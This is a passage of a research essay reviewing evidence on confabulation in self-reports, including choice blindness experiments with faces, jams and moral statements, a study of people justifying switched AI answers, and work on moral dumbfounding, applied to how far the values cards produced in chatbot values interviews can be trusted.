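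Nisbett and Wilson noticed that experts' stated weights usually bore at least some relation to the fitted ones. They explained that stockbrokers and clinicians learn rules about what ought to matter and could recite them without introspecting. They asked for studies that would compare people's accuracy about themselves with their accuracy about a colleague. Morris and colleagues came close to this by comparing choosers with paid observers in a setting where nobody had taught the choosers any rules, and found that the choosers were more accurate.

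### Saying, looking and weighing

Attentional policies are claims about attention, which a weight measures only indirectly. Researchers in a related field ask people about attention directly. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ on several attributes, usually including cost, and researchers calculate from the choices how much people would pay for an improvement. The calculation goes wrong if people ignore the cost, so researchers often ask at the end which attributes people ignored. They call the answers stated attribute non-attendance.

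Researchers can check what people say about an attribute's influence against its weight in a model fitted to their choices, and against a recording of where they looked. *Lost in the crowd?* (Spinks and Mortimer, 2016) used eye tracking in a choice experiment to test whether consumers process additional information when a decision is already complex. A shopper who says she ignored the price is wrong about its influence if her choices shift whenever it changes. Eye tracking can also show that a shopper never looked at a price she says she considered.

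It is hard to judge the report of a shopper who looked at the price, says she considered it, and chose as if it made no difference. She may be confabulating, or she may have checked the price every time and never found a gap large enough to change her mind. In the second case, what she says about her attention is true, even though the fitted weight is zero. Cards for important values could easily be like this. A man may always consider whether he is about to break a promise, but this may almost never change what he does, because he is so rarely about to break one.

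Eye tracking does not settle such cases, because people can look at something without noticing it. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review of the field, describes people who fix their eyes on an attribute but miss it because their attention is on something else. Participants also use up to a fifth more of the information in front of them when an experiment gives them an incentive to choose as they really would. Hypothetical questions may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people attend to when a choice has consequences.

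Statements about attention also vary with how researchers collect them. *Mode and Frame Matter*, a comparison of survey methods, found that members of an internet panel were more likely to say they had considered everything than people who sat with a trained interviewer. The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps the panel members were more thorough, or perhaps it is easier to tick a box saying so when nobody is watching. Researchers can't tell which from the statements alone, and those are all that a values interview collects.

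### What survives of premise 2

Premise 2 is well supported for outside influences. People fail to notice the effects of position, of a word they have just memorized, or of a stranger's manner, and they deny these effects when asked. Newell and Shanks have shown that some of these failures are weaker evidence for the premise than they seem, but they have not shown that people generally detect such influences. The word "often" in the premise seems too strong for the features people weigh, at least when the features are in plain view and the choices are recent. Under those conditions, renters know most of what moved them, and know it better than an observer does.

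In a values interview, by contrast, the considerations are not laid out in a table, and the participant may have made the choice only once, years ago, like the woman who recalled a pregnancy scare in college. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the circumstances and fall back on the usual explanation for such a choice. Newell and Shanks, who disagree with them about most things, also want researchers to ask as soon as possible after the decision and to provide the cues that were present at the time. On this evidence, a card about a recent and familiar kind of choice deserves considerably more trust than a card about a memorable crisis.

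A card like Ruth's can still be true when its owner has missed an outside influence. The kind of error the students made about the teacher's accent is more dangerous. A manager who dislikes an employee may start to hear his bluntness as disrespect, and sincerely tell an interviewer that she attends to whether people treat each other with respect. Her card would describe a real and attractive value that had little to do with how she treated him.

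## Choice blindness and the reasons people give for choices they did not make

The detergent experiment could not identify which students had given a false reason, and nobody can rerun the manager's dealings with her employee to see what she was responding to. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by letting people choose, secretly handing them the option they had turned down, and asking why they had picked it.

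Many people explained the choice as though they had made it. Choice blindness is the researchers' term for failing to object when an option one did not choose is presented as one's own choice. The term describes only behavior, so it applies whether people missed the switch or noticed it and kept quiet. Much of the dispute about these experiments is over which of the two happened.

### A card trick

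In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which of the two they found more attractive. The experimenter held up both photographs, the participant pointed to one, and the experimenter then laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On six of the 15 trials, the participant picked it up and immediately explained the choice while looking at it.

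On three of those six trials, the participant received the wrong face. The experimenter held two cards in each hand, with the other face hidden behind the visible one. Johansson's doctoral thesis on these experiments, *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes the switch, which a professional magician helped design. The front card had a black back that matched the tabletop. When the experimenter slid the hidden card forward, the front card stayed behind, invisible against the table, until the experimenter's sleeve swept it away. The participant saw neither face for about two seconds.

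The researchers scored a switch as noticed at once if the participant gave any sign that something was wrong. Afterwards they asked everyone what they thought of the experiment, and then whether anything had seemed odd. Finally, they explained the trick and asked whether the participant had noticed any switches. Anyone who said yes could pick out the photographs that might have been switched, and the scoring was generous because these late claims also counted as detections. If the interview had stopped at the question about anything odd, the researchers would have recorded only one late detection.

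People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at once, and including later claims to have noticed raised the total to no more than 26%. Even people with unlimited time and the less similar pairs noticed no more than 27% at once. Before explaining the trick, the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had reported no switches, and 84% of them said they would have spotted the switch.

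Some of the reasons people gave can't have been reasons for their original choice. For example, one person picked a blonde woman, received a photograph of a dark-haired one, and said they had chosen her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the face the person had originally picked, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons fitted either face because they mentioned features everyone has, such as eyes or a nose.

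So at least some people confabulated, and this time the researchers could point to the individual reports.

### Comparing the two kinds of reason

In 2005, independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between people's explanations of choices they had made and of choices they had not. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences in a new set of reports from 80 people. Of these reports, 228 were about real choices and 163 were about switched ones, where the person had not noticed the switch. Some participants simply gave their reasons, in about 20 words on average. The experimenter encouraged others to go on for up to a minute, and they averaged 97 words.

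The researchers measured features such as hedges ("perhaps", "I suppose"), pauses, laughter, pronouns and nouns. According to Johansson's thesis, only two of 30 measures differed, and only in the longer reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of people's words when they explained real choices and 7.8% when they explained switched ones. For positive adjectives, the figures were 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 reports. Applying 30 measures to both short and long reports makes about 60 tests, and chance alone would produce about three positive results at the usual 5% threshold, so these two differences are no evidence that the two kinds of report differ.

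A computer analysis of word meanings also failed to distinguish reports about choices people had made from reports about choices they had not. It did find large differences between men's and women's reports, which makes it less likely that the method was too crude. But the reports contained little to analyse. People mentioned nice eyes, neat hair or a generous nose, and about half of what they said was not strictly about the choice. If ordinary reasons for liking a face are this general, they would suit most faces, and the two sets of reports would probably look alike.

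### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, used the method in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn it over while closing it. For each shopper, the researchers switched either the jam or the tea. After each choice, the shopper sampled the "chosen" product again and explained what was better about it.

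Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of the switches and claimed at the end to have noticed another 6% or 7%. In about another 12%, they said the product tasted or smelled different the second time, such as stronger or sweeter. The researchers counted all three as detection, for a total of 33.3% of the switches for jam and 32.2% for tea. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected no more than half of the switches.

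The remarks about a stronger or sweeter taste fall between noticing the switch and missing it. A shopper who says that the jam now seems sweeter has detected a real difference but explained it away, and she wrongly believes she is tasting the jam she chose.

Half of the shoppers knew that they would take home whichever product they chose. The researchers expected this to make them more careful, but with tea, those expecting a gift detected 19.6% of switches, while the others detected 46.3%. The gift made no difference with jam, which counts against the explanation that people are slower to complain about a present.

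Moral opinions are much closer to the subject of a values interview. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, approached 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard holding a questionnaire with 12 moral statements. For 81 people, these were general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 saw statements about issues then prominent in the Swedish news, including government surveillance of email, prostitution, and sheltering migrants whom the state had ordered to leave. Everyone rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 9.

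Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to it. When the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue there and came off, revealing reversed versions of the same statements. A participant who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to carry out mass surveillance of email now had a mark of strong agreement beside the claim that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain the ratings. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each position, with questions such as "so you do agree that [statement]?"

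People noticed 33.8% of the reversals of general principles at once and claimed afterwards to have noticed about another tenth. For current issues, they noticed 48.6% at once and claimed almost none later. A little over half of all reversals went undetected. Each person faced two reversals, and 69% of people accepted at least one. Those who noticed a reversal didn't suspect a trick, and said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

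Three raters then read what people said about each statement and judged where on the scale the speaker stood, without knowing the original rating or which version the person was explaining. Their judgments correlated at 0.71 with the positions people had been tricked into on the reversed statements, and at 0.59 with people's real positions on the ordinary ones. At least once, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view.

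Weak opinions don't fully explain this. The reversals that people missed had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. People noticed more often when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31.4% of reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more often than the rest. Politically active people did seem to notice more of the reversals on the current issues, which suggests that people who have argued about a particular question before are harder to mislead about what they think.

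This is the most worrying of the Lund experiments for anyone who collects stated values, though a few of its features make the result less alarming. Participants saw what looked like their own mark on paper, and an experimenter read it back to them. Many people would trust that over their memory of a rating they made a few minutes earlier. A reasonably informed Swede would also have heard the arguments for and against each statement, so a woman who opposes surveillance can argue for it without inventing anything. Her speech shows that she has lost track of her position, but not that she would have made up her reasons for opposing surveillance if asked for them.

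The participants had also given no reasons before the switch. They had only circled a number, just as the people in the face and jar experiments had only pointed. The experiments therefore show how easily people accept a switched choice when they haven't explained the original, but not whether someone who has just spent 15 minutes explaining a value would accept its opposite.

### People who compare AI answers

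In a study of switched AI answers, Wu also asked people for their reasons. The 50 participants, recruited online, each judged 20 pairs of answers. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them an answer on a new page, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected to a switch.

Wu sorted the justifications for the 200 switched answers by which answer they drew on:

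| Justification | Number of 200 |
|---|---|
| Says that the answer shown is not the one selected | 18 |
| Fits the original answer and not the one shown | 69 |
| Fits the switched answer and not the original | 42 |
| Too vague to assign to either | 71 |

The 42 that fit the switched answer are the clearest candidates for confabulation. In one, a participant picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed one saying that Lucifer is itself a planet, the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised that detail as specific and accurate.

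In the larger group, however, people gave reasons for the answer they had really chosen, even though the wrong one was on the screen. Of the 111 undetected cases that could be assigned to an answer, 62% fit the original. Wu regards these as a sign of implicit memory, in which people respond to the switch without being able to report it. A more mundane explanation is that they never read the second page properly. A paid online worker who has just compared two answers knows what to write and has little reason to reread the text. Such a worker would miss the switch but still know which answer they chose, so the reason they typed may well be true.

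The study is small. Each of the 50 participants had four switches, so the 200 switches are not independent tests. Language models sorted the justifications, with manual checks, and a second round of model ratings moved 13 of them out of the group that fit the switched answer. The design also made switches hard to spot. The page did not show the letter, A or B, of the answer the participant had picked. It also did not show the two answers side by side, a view that professional labelling tools often keep on screen throughout.

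It is also unclear how many people really missed the switches. In their justifications and a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switching. Nine of them described it afterwards although they had never objected during the task. This matters a good deal for studying reasons, because a person who knows they are explaining the wrong answer is not confabulating. It may not matter for labels, as Wu argues, because a developer receives the same label whether the person missed the switch or kept quiet about it.

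### Noticing without saying so

Covert detection is noticing a switch but not saying so. The Lund researchers had considered it and thought it unlikely to explain much. Johansson points out that people first said they would notice such a switch and then seemed astonished to learn that one had happened. It would be odd to fake both. Across the experiments in the thesis, about 470 people let some 790 switches pass, and Johansson doubts that the researchers misclassified all of them.

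Misclassifying only some of them would be enough to change the results a lot. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues set out to count the silent detections. They ran two experiments on a computer. In the first, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and picked the one they thought had been rated more beautiful in a competition. In the second, 23 people picked the more attractive of two women's faces in black and white, much as in the original study. Each person made 30 choices. After eight of these, the screen showed the rejected picture for five seconds, and the participant explained the choice aloud.

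At the end, the researchers explained the switches, gave participants a sheet with all 30 pairs, and asked them to mark the switched ones. The researchers could then compare what participants had said at the time with what they could identify later.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 328 | 184 |
| Reported during the task | 56% | 60% |
| Correctly marked afterwards | 84% | 43% |
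| Neither reported nor marked | 7% | 26% |
| Unreported switches correctly marked | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

The last row leaves out a few ambiguous remarks. Its two figures add up to 135 of 206, or 65.5%, which is the basis for the claim that people had noticed about two thirds of the switches they didn't report.

The total combines two very different results. With photographs, choice blindness almost disappeared. With faces, people marked only 29% of the switches they had not mentioned. The total therefore comes mostly from the photographs, which the Lund group did not use, so the face results are more relevant to understanding the 2005 experiment.

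The 29% is probably too low, however. People marked only 53% of the face switches that they had openly reported during the task, so the sheet missed almost half of the ones they had definitely noticed. It also picked up some lucky guesses, because they wrongly marked about 9% of the pairs that nobody had switched. Suppose that people remembered their silent discoveries as well as their spoken ones, and guessed at the same rate for the rest. If *n* is the number of the 68 unreported switches that they noticed, then

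0.53*n* + 0.09(68 − *n*) = 20

which gives an *n* of about 32, or nearly half. This is only a rough correction, since saying something aloud probably makes it easier to remember. But it suggests that even with faces, a good part of the silence was not blindness.

People's explanations for their silence support this. All 41 people in the photograph experiment said afterwards that they had noticed switches. Ten had never mentioned one during the task, and nine of these ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two switches, said "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained why they had chosen it. Most of those who reported only some of the switches had at first suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program was faulty.

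Participants' pupils also tended to widen when the rejected picture appeared, whether or not they reported the switch. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as surprise. An earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues, including members of the Lund group, had found the same widening when people didn't report a switch. They concluded that these participants were unaware of the switch and were making more mental effort. In their study, pupils widened more when people did report a switch, but Grassi and colleagues found no such difference.

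The pupil data can't show which reading is right. Pupils respond to effort as well as to surprise, and neither response proves that a person knows what has happened. In the face experiment, pupils widened even for switches that people neither reported nor marked on the sheet. Grassi and colleagues could say that people noticed these switches and forgot them, while Pärnamets and colleagues could say that people never noticed them. Also, every switched trial showed a rejected picture and every ordinary trial a chosen one, so people may have reacted differently because they liked the rejected picture less or had looked at it less. The sheet and the interviews are better evidence for covert detection than the pupil data.

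Grassi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Some of the pupil comparisons rest on very few trials, and the researchers did not control for how striking or memorable the pictures were. Marking a sheet afterwards is also an indirect measure of what someone noticed at the time. A participant who has just learned about the switches might see photographs of a waterfall and a bridge, remember praising the waterfall, realise that they much prefer the bridge, and infer that the photographs had been switched. They would then mark the pair correctly without having noticed the switch when it happened.

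People also have far more opportunity to become suspicious with eight switches in 30 trials than with three in 15, and reports did increase as the task went on. The first switch is therefore the fairest comparison with the older studies. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of 41 people reported the first switch at the time, which is not far from the rates at Lund, but 31 marked it correctly afterwards.

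A participant who notices the swap but stays silent would have different motives in a card trick than at a computer. Someone who pointed at one photograph and was handed another cannot blame a wrong key press. They have to doubt either their own memory or the person across the table, and Grassi and colleagues think many people would rather doubt their memory. The researchers expect covert detection in both settings but tested for it only on a computer.

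### Four ways to defend the wrong choice

A person who explains a choice they didn't make may have missed the switch, noticed it and kept quiet, changed their mind, or never cared which option they got. Each of these explanations has different implications for the reasons people give for their actual choices.

If people miss the switch, their memory of the choice was too faint to clash with what they see. They then look at the photo in their hand and find something to like about the face. This is confabulation in the full sense, and it suggests that they may work out their reasons the same way when they are holding the face they chose. The best evidence of confabulation comes from reports that mention a feature only the switched face has, provided the speaker hadn't noticed the switch.

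A person who misses a switch may still have been able to notice it. Johansson and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they had no doubt most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if their task had been to look for them. The participants were relaxed and trusting, as people normally are when they make small choices. A participant in a values interview has more reason to be alert, because the chatbot presents the draft card so that they can correct it.

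People who notice the switch and keep quiet know that the reasons they give are not why they chose. They are being polite, or playing along with what they take to be the task. Their behavior is slight evidence that their ordinary reasons are true rather than false, because they knew their own choice well enough to recognise the wrong one. But if people will defend a photograph they know they rejected, because they assume the researchers meant to show it to them, they may also approve a card in the values interview that they know is slightly wrong.

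Others may look at the second photograph and decide that it is just as good. What they say then accurately describes what they like about it now, but not why they made their original choice. This is an error if we want to know what caused the choice, but it may be good information about what the person would endorse, though that preference formed only a few seconds earlier. Such changes can persist. Johansson reports early results in which people who chose again from the same pairs tended to pick the face they had been handed the first time.

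Indifference probably explains many of the cases with faces and photographs. One participant in Grassi and colleagues' study in Tübingen called a choice a 50:50 decision, and in both of their experiments people reported switches more often when they had been confident in their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of switches. When people barely prefer one option, they may have no reason for their choice, and any reason they give will be filler. This casts doubt on the reasons people give for trivial choices, but much less on their reasons for choices they care about. Still, the people who marked a 1 or a 9 on a moral question and then argued for the reverse are hard to describe as indifferent.

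The experiments seldom separate these cases, because most record only whether a person objected. An objection is ambiguous too. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected, with very high confidence, a face they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. They seem to have checked the result against what their hand had done rather than what they liked. So some people who catch a switch may be remembering that they pointed left, and may know no more about their reasons than those who miss it.

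### Whether ordinary reasons are invented too

The most ambitious conclusion from these experiments is that people may also invent the reasons they give for choices they did make. If people invent reasons for switched choices, and nobody can tell these from the reasons they give for real choices, the same process may produce both. Johansson says only that the results might indicate this. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had called it a radical reading, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting has to be argued for.

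Each step of the inference has a gap. Two reports can sound alike but have different origins. A witness who saw a red car and a witness who wrongly remembers seeing one may describe it with equal confidence and detail. A court that can't tell them apart can conclude that confidence is a poor guide, but not that neither of them saw a red car.

Even if the same process produces both kinds of report, it could be accurate in one case and not in the other. A customer might tell her husband the price of a jar of honey by reading the label on the shelf. This method works unless someone has swapped the labels, in which case she will give the wrong price just as confidently. Similarly, someone who can't recall why they chose a face may look at it again and notice the eyes. If it is the face they chose, the eyes that please them now are quite likely what pleased them ten seconds ago, so the reason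 they reconstruct may still be true.

Such reconstruction depends on people responding to the features the same way the second time, and sometimes they won't. The verdict can change how a feature strikes people, as it did with the students and the teacher's accent, and a person who believes they chose a face may start to see more in it than before. Reconstruction also can't recover an outside influence that left no trace in the object, such as the order in which Ruth read two letters.

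A switching experiment can't measure this success rate. On the switched trials, the researchers know that some reasons are false because the person chose something else. On the ordinary trials, they don't know why the person chose as they did, so they can't tell which reasons are true. Finding that out takes an experiment like the one Morris and colleagues ran with homes. Their participants would have done much worse if their usual reasons had no connection to their choices.

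In the thesis, Johansson does not deny that people can consciously weigh reasons for and against a choice, or that they can later remember some of what they told themselves. This limit on the claim matters for values because someone who spent a month deciding whether to move a parent into a care home has far more to remember than someone who looked at two faces for four seconds.

The experiments do establish that a fluent, detailed and confident reason can be false, and that you can't tell this from how people say it. When people explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact turned down, they gave as much detail as they did for a face they had chosen. This counts against the claim that values cards are hard to fabricate. The comparison is not quite fair, since those people were holding the photograph and could describe what they saw in it. A participant recalling how they comforted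 a friend has nothing to look at, but they know what a good friend is supposed to notice and could draw on that instead.

The experiments also show how little an interviewer can conclude when somebody accepts a description without correcting it. The participant who approved the "Religious Adherence" card may not have noticed how it differed from what they had said. They may also have noticed but not wanted to correct the chatbot a third time, decided that they agreed with the new items, or not minded much what the card said. The researchers could have learned more by showing the participant the transcript beside the card and asking which items were theirs.

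## Moral reasons produced after the judgment

A woman hears that her cousin has moved his mother into a care home, and disapproves at once. When a friend asks why, she thinks for a moment and says that he never asked his mother what she wanted. Her answer is a rationalization, a justification that someone builds after making a judgment on other grounds. It may still be a good justification, because he ought to have asked, regardless of when she thought of it. She confabulates only if she sincerely but wrongly says that his failure to ask made her disapprove.

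Explaining a judgment and justifying it are easy to confuse because a "why" question can be a request for either. A researcher who asks a shopper why she chose a pair of stockings wants to know what led to the choice. Someone who asks why an act is wrong usually wants an argument, which doesn't have to recount how the speaker reached the judgment.

A reason that someone produces after a judgment can also become their real reason for holding it. Suppose the woman learns that the mother had asked to move, and withdraws her criticism. Her verdict had come to depend on the reason she gave, even though that reason didn't produce it. If she instead finds a new complaint, and another when that one fails, her verdict probably depends on something she hasn't mentioned.

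### Haidt's sequence

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that the woman's case is typical. On his social intuitionist model, moral judgments usually come from intuitions, which are verdicts that appear suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Applied to the care home, the usual sequence has four steps:

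1. The woman hears the news, and an intuition gives her the verdict that her cousin did wrong.
2. When she has to explain herself, she searches for arguments that support this verdict.
3. She gives the arguments to her friend. If they change the friend's mind, they do so by triggering a new intuition, perhaps by making the friend picture the mother alone in a strange room.
4. The friend may also come to disapprove without any argument, just because someone she likes disapproves.

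The friend may then answer with reasons of her own, and the sequence starts again in the other direction. So Haidt gives reasons a causal role, but mostly in changing other people's judgments. He also allows that people may, on their own, reason their way to a verdict against their first intuition, which he expects mainly when that intuition is weak. Or they may imagine themselves in another person's place and feel a competing intuition. He thinks both are uncommon outside philosophy.

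Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, and much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment. But one of his examples concerns abortion, which Klingefjord and colleagues also asked their participants about. Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and concluded that this belief shapes their judgment of abortion. Haidt replied that the judgment could equally well produce the belief. Both explanations fit the correlation, and both fit an interview in which someone says that abortion is wrong because life is sacred.

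Plenty of evidence shows that people reason towards conclusions they favour, but *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, points out that most of this evidence concerns people's judgments about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. People usually have no such personal stake when they judge strangers, but participants in a values interview do, because they are describing what kind of person they are.

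### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

The best-known evidence for the model comes from *Moral dumbfounding*, a departmental report from Lund University that was never peer reviewed. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was OK and then argued against every reason for condemning it, pointing out, for example, that pregnancy was not a danger and that nobody was harmed.

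At first 20% said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% kept their verdict, and many of them eventually admitted that they couldn't explain it but were still sure the act was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, in which people are puzzled but stubbornly keep a judgment without reasons to support it. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that it flustered some students, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and saw no need for an explanation.

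In a follow-up, half of the participants had to do a distracting task at the same time. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a passage from Haidt and Björklund reporting that the distraction made people more dumbfounded but changed neither their verdicts nor how easily the interviewer could persuade them. Haidt's model predicts this result if reasoning supplies the arguments but not the verdict.

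The 68% is a poor measure of how many people lacked reasons, because it counts everyone who still disapproved. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most of them disapproved because they didn't believe the story. When 24 students rated how believable its assurances were, from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

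Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the original standard, this was a successful replication. Yet all 21 said at the end that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to, or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

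In a third study, 53 students gave their verdict, and weeks later said whether they believed the assurances and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought harmless violations acceptable. Four of these 14 had condemned the siblings. After interviews about the inconsistency, one still personally condemned them but couldn't support his view, so the researchers' estimate is 1 in 53.

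That estimate is low partly because its denominator includes the students who had reasons. It is more informative to compare the two groups. Four of the 14 students without either kind of reason condemned the act, against about 32 of the other 39, so verdicts and reasons went together. But the students could have reached the verdict first and expected harm because of it, as Haidt suggested about abortion. Royzman and colleagues grant that this may happen, but reply that a student who sincerely expects harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever the expectation came from. This answers the charge that the students had no reasons, but it doesn't show whether those reasons produced their verdicts.

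Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people who believe every word of the story could still have a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, because the two took a risk. We condemn drunk drivers for the same reason, even when they get home safely. In a version that made Julie and Mark first cousins, to get a wider spread of verdicts, the perceived risk of harm correlated with the perceived wrongness of the act at 0.64 in one sample and 0.61 in another. In the second sample, disgust correlated with wrongness even more strongly, at 0.80.

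Correlations can't settle which came first, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Some participants read three ways in which the cousins could have caused harm, such as their families finding out. Others read three irrelevant changes, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Average ratings of wrongness on a seven-point scale were 5.04 in the first group and 4.57 in the second. Thinking about a reason can therefore make a verdict harsher, but the effect is small, and it doesn't show that people who hadn't read the list were already judging by risk.

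### What counts as having a reason

Cillian McHugh and several colleagues have tried to find out how much dumbfounding remains once researchers account for these objections. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies with rates of 20% and 16%, counting only people who admitted to having no reason. The rates rose to 32% and 24% when bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" were also counted. Researchers disagree about whether to count these declarations. Royzman and colleagues regard "incest is wrong" as a moral rule that someone applies to a case, and a person who holds such a rule has a reason.

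McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that Royzman and colleagues credited people with reasons too easily. Someone who ticks a box agreeing that the siblings might be harmed may be seeing that reason for the first time. Mentioning a reason unprompted and applying it consistently in other situations would be better evidence that a person's verdict rests on it. Few participants mentioned, endorsed and consistently applied the reason about harm, and under these stricter criteria dumbfounding reappeared. The paper also argues, fairly, that the interviews that reduced four cases to one involved social pressure too, since participants were told that their answers were inconsistent and invited to revise them.

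McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, studied the question outside the West with an online task. Participants judged four stories, read counterarguments, and then said either that nothing was wrong, that the act was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of one. Half of the 42 Chinese participants who saw all four stories chose the last answer at least once, as did 49% of 181 Indian participants. The rates for any single story were much lower. Among the Indian participants, they ranged from 11%, for a man who steals a drug to save his wife, to 26%, for pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. In a third sample, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, the rates were somewhat lower, between 9% and 19%.

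These figures may be a little high, because by the second story participants knew that if they claimed to have a reason, they would have to type it on the next page. But the figures suggest that dumbfounding is not limited to incest, since familiar dilemmas with obvious considerations on both sides produced it about as often as the taboos did.

Some people may also fall silent because the reason is too large to put into a sentence. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, draw on long fieldwork in Madagascar, where people say that incest ruins crops and overturns canoes but can't satisfactorily explain why. The two anthropologists think that people asked about incest consider both whether the couple are to blame and what would become of kinship if incest were allowed. They suspect that the American students did the same. An interviewer who rebuts points about contraception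 doesn't address the question about kinship.

Together, the replies refute the claim that most people condemn Julie and Mark for no reason. They don't show that people's stated reasons produced their verdicts. The dumbfounding interview isn't a good way to find out, because it asks people to defend a principle, such as that incest is wrong, and someone may know which principle they are applying without being able to defend it.

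### Three principles, and who could state them

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) make this last point in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, and their experiment avoids the problem. They established which principles people's verdicts followed before asking for reasons. On a website, 332 people rated how permissible harmful acts were in pairs of stories that differed in a single respect.

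In one set of stories, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, which stops it. Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling but doesn't. Frank pushes the man off with his hands. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track but, as a side effect, drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests whether people think harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions. Comparing Evan with Frank tests whether they think harm is worse when it involves physical contact. Comparing Evan with Dennis tests whether they think harm is worse when it is the means to a goal than when it is a foreseen side effect.

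On average, people's ratings followed all three principles. The researchers then showed each participant up to five pairs of stories that the participant had rated in line with a principle. They presented the two stories side by side and asked the participant to justify rating them differently. A justification counted as adequate if it named a factual difference that could account for the ratings. The percentages below are shares of the 526 justifications, and one person could give several.

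| Principle | Adequate | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

People's failure to explain their moral judgments varied by principle and was greatest for the one about means and side effects. A general inability to explain such judgments should have led to about equal failure on all three principles, since the task was the same and Evan's story appeared in a comparison for each. The results also held when the researchers allowed for how far apart the ratings in each pair were. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested the principle about means and side effects separately in a large web sample and again found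 that most people could not give a justification that fitted their judgments.

When people had no adequate answer, some said they must have clicked the wrong button, or assumed facts that contradicted the story. These explanations were about three times as common for pairs contrasting means with side effects as for pairs contrasting actions with omissions. A few may have been true. But wrong clicks should be equally likely whatever principle a pair was testing, so Cushman and colleagues conclude that some people confabulated because they couldn't explain their judgments.

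The 81% may overstate how many participants consciously used the principle when judging. The two stories were side by side and differed in one respect, so a participant could have worked out the principle afterwards by comparing them. The researchers say the method is better at showing that people lack conscious access to a principle than at showing that they used it consciously. People might find even the principle about actions harder to state in a values interview, which doesn't supply matched pairs.

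The answers about contact raise a different problem for a values card. Most people could name the principle, but some rejected it as soon as they saw it. One participant admitted to being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". A card that left out physical contact would accurately describe what this person was willing to endorse, but not how they had judged the two cases.

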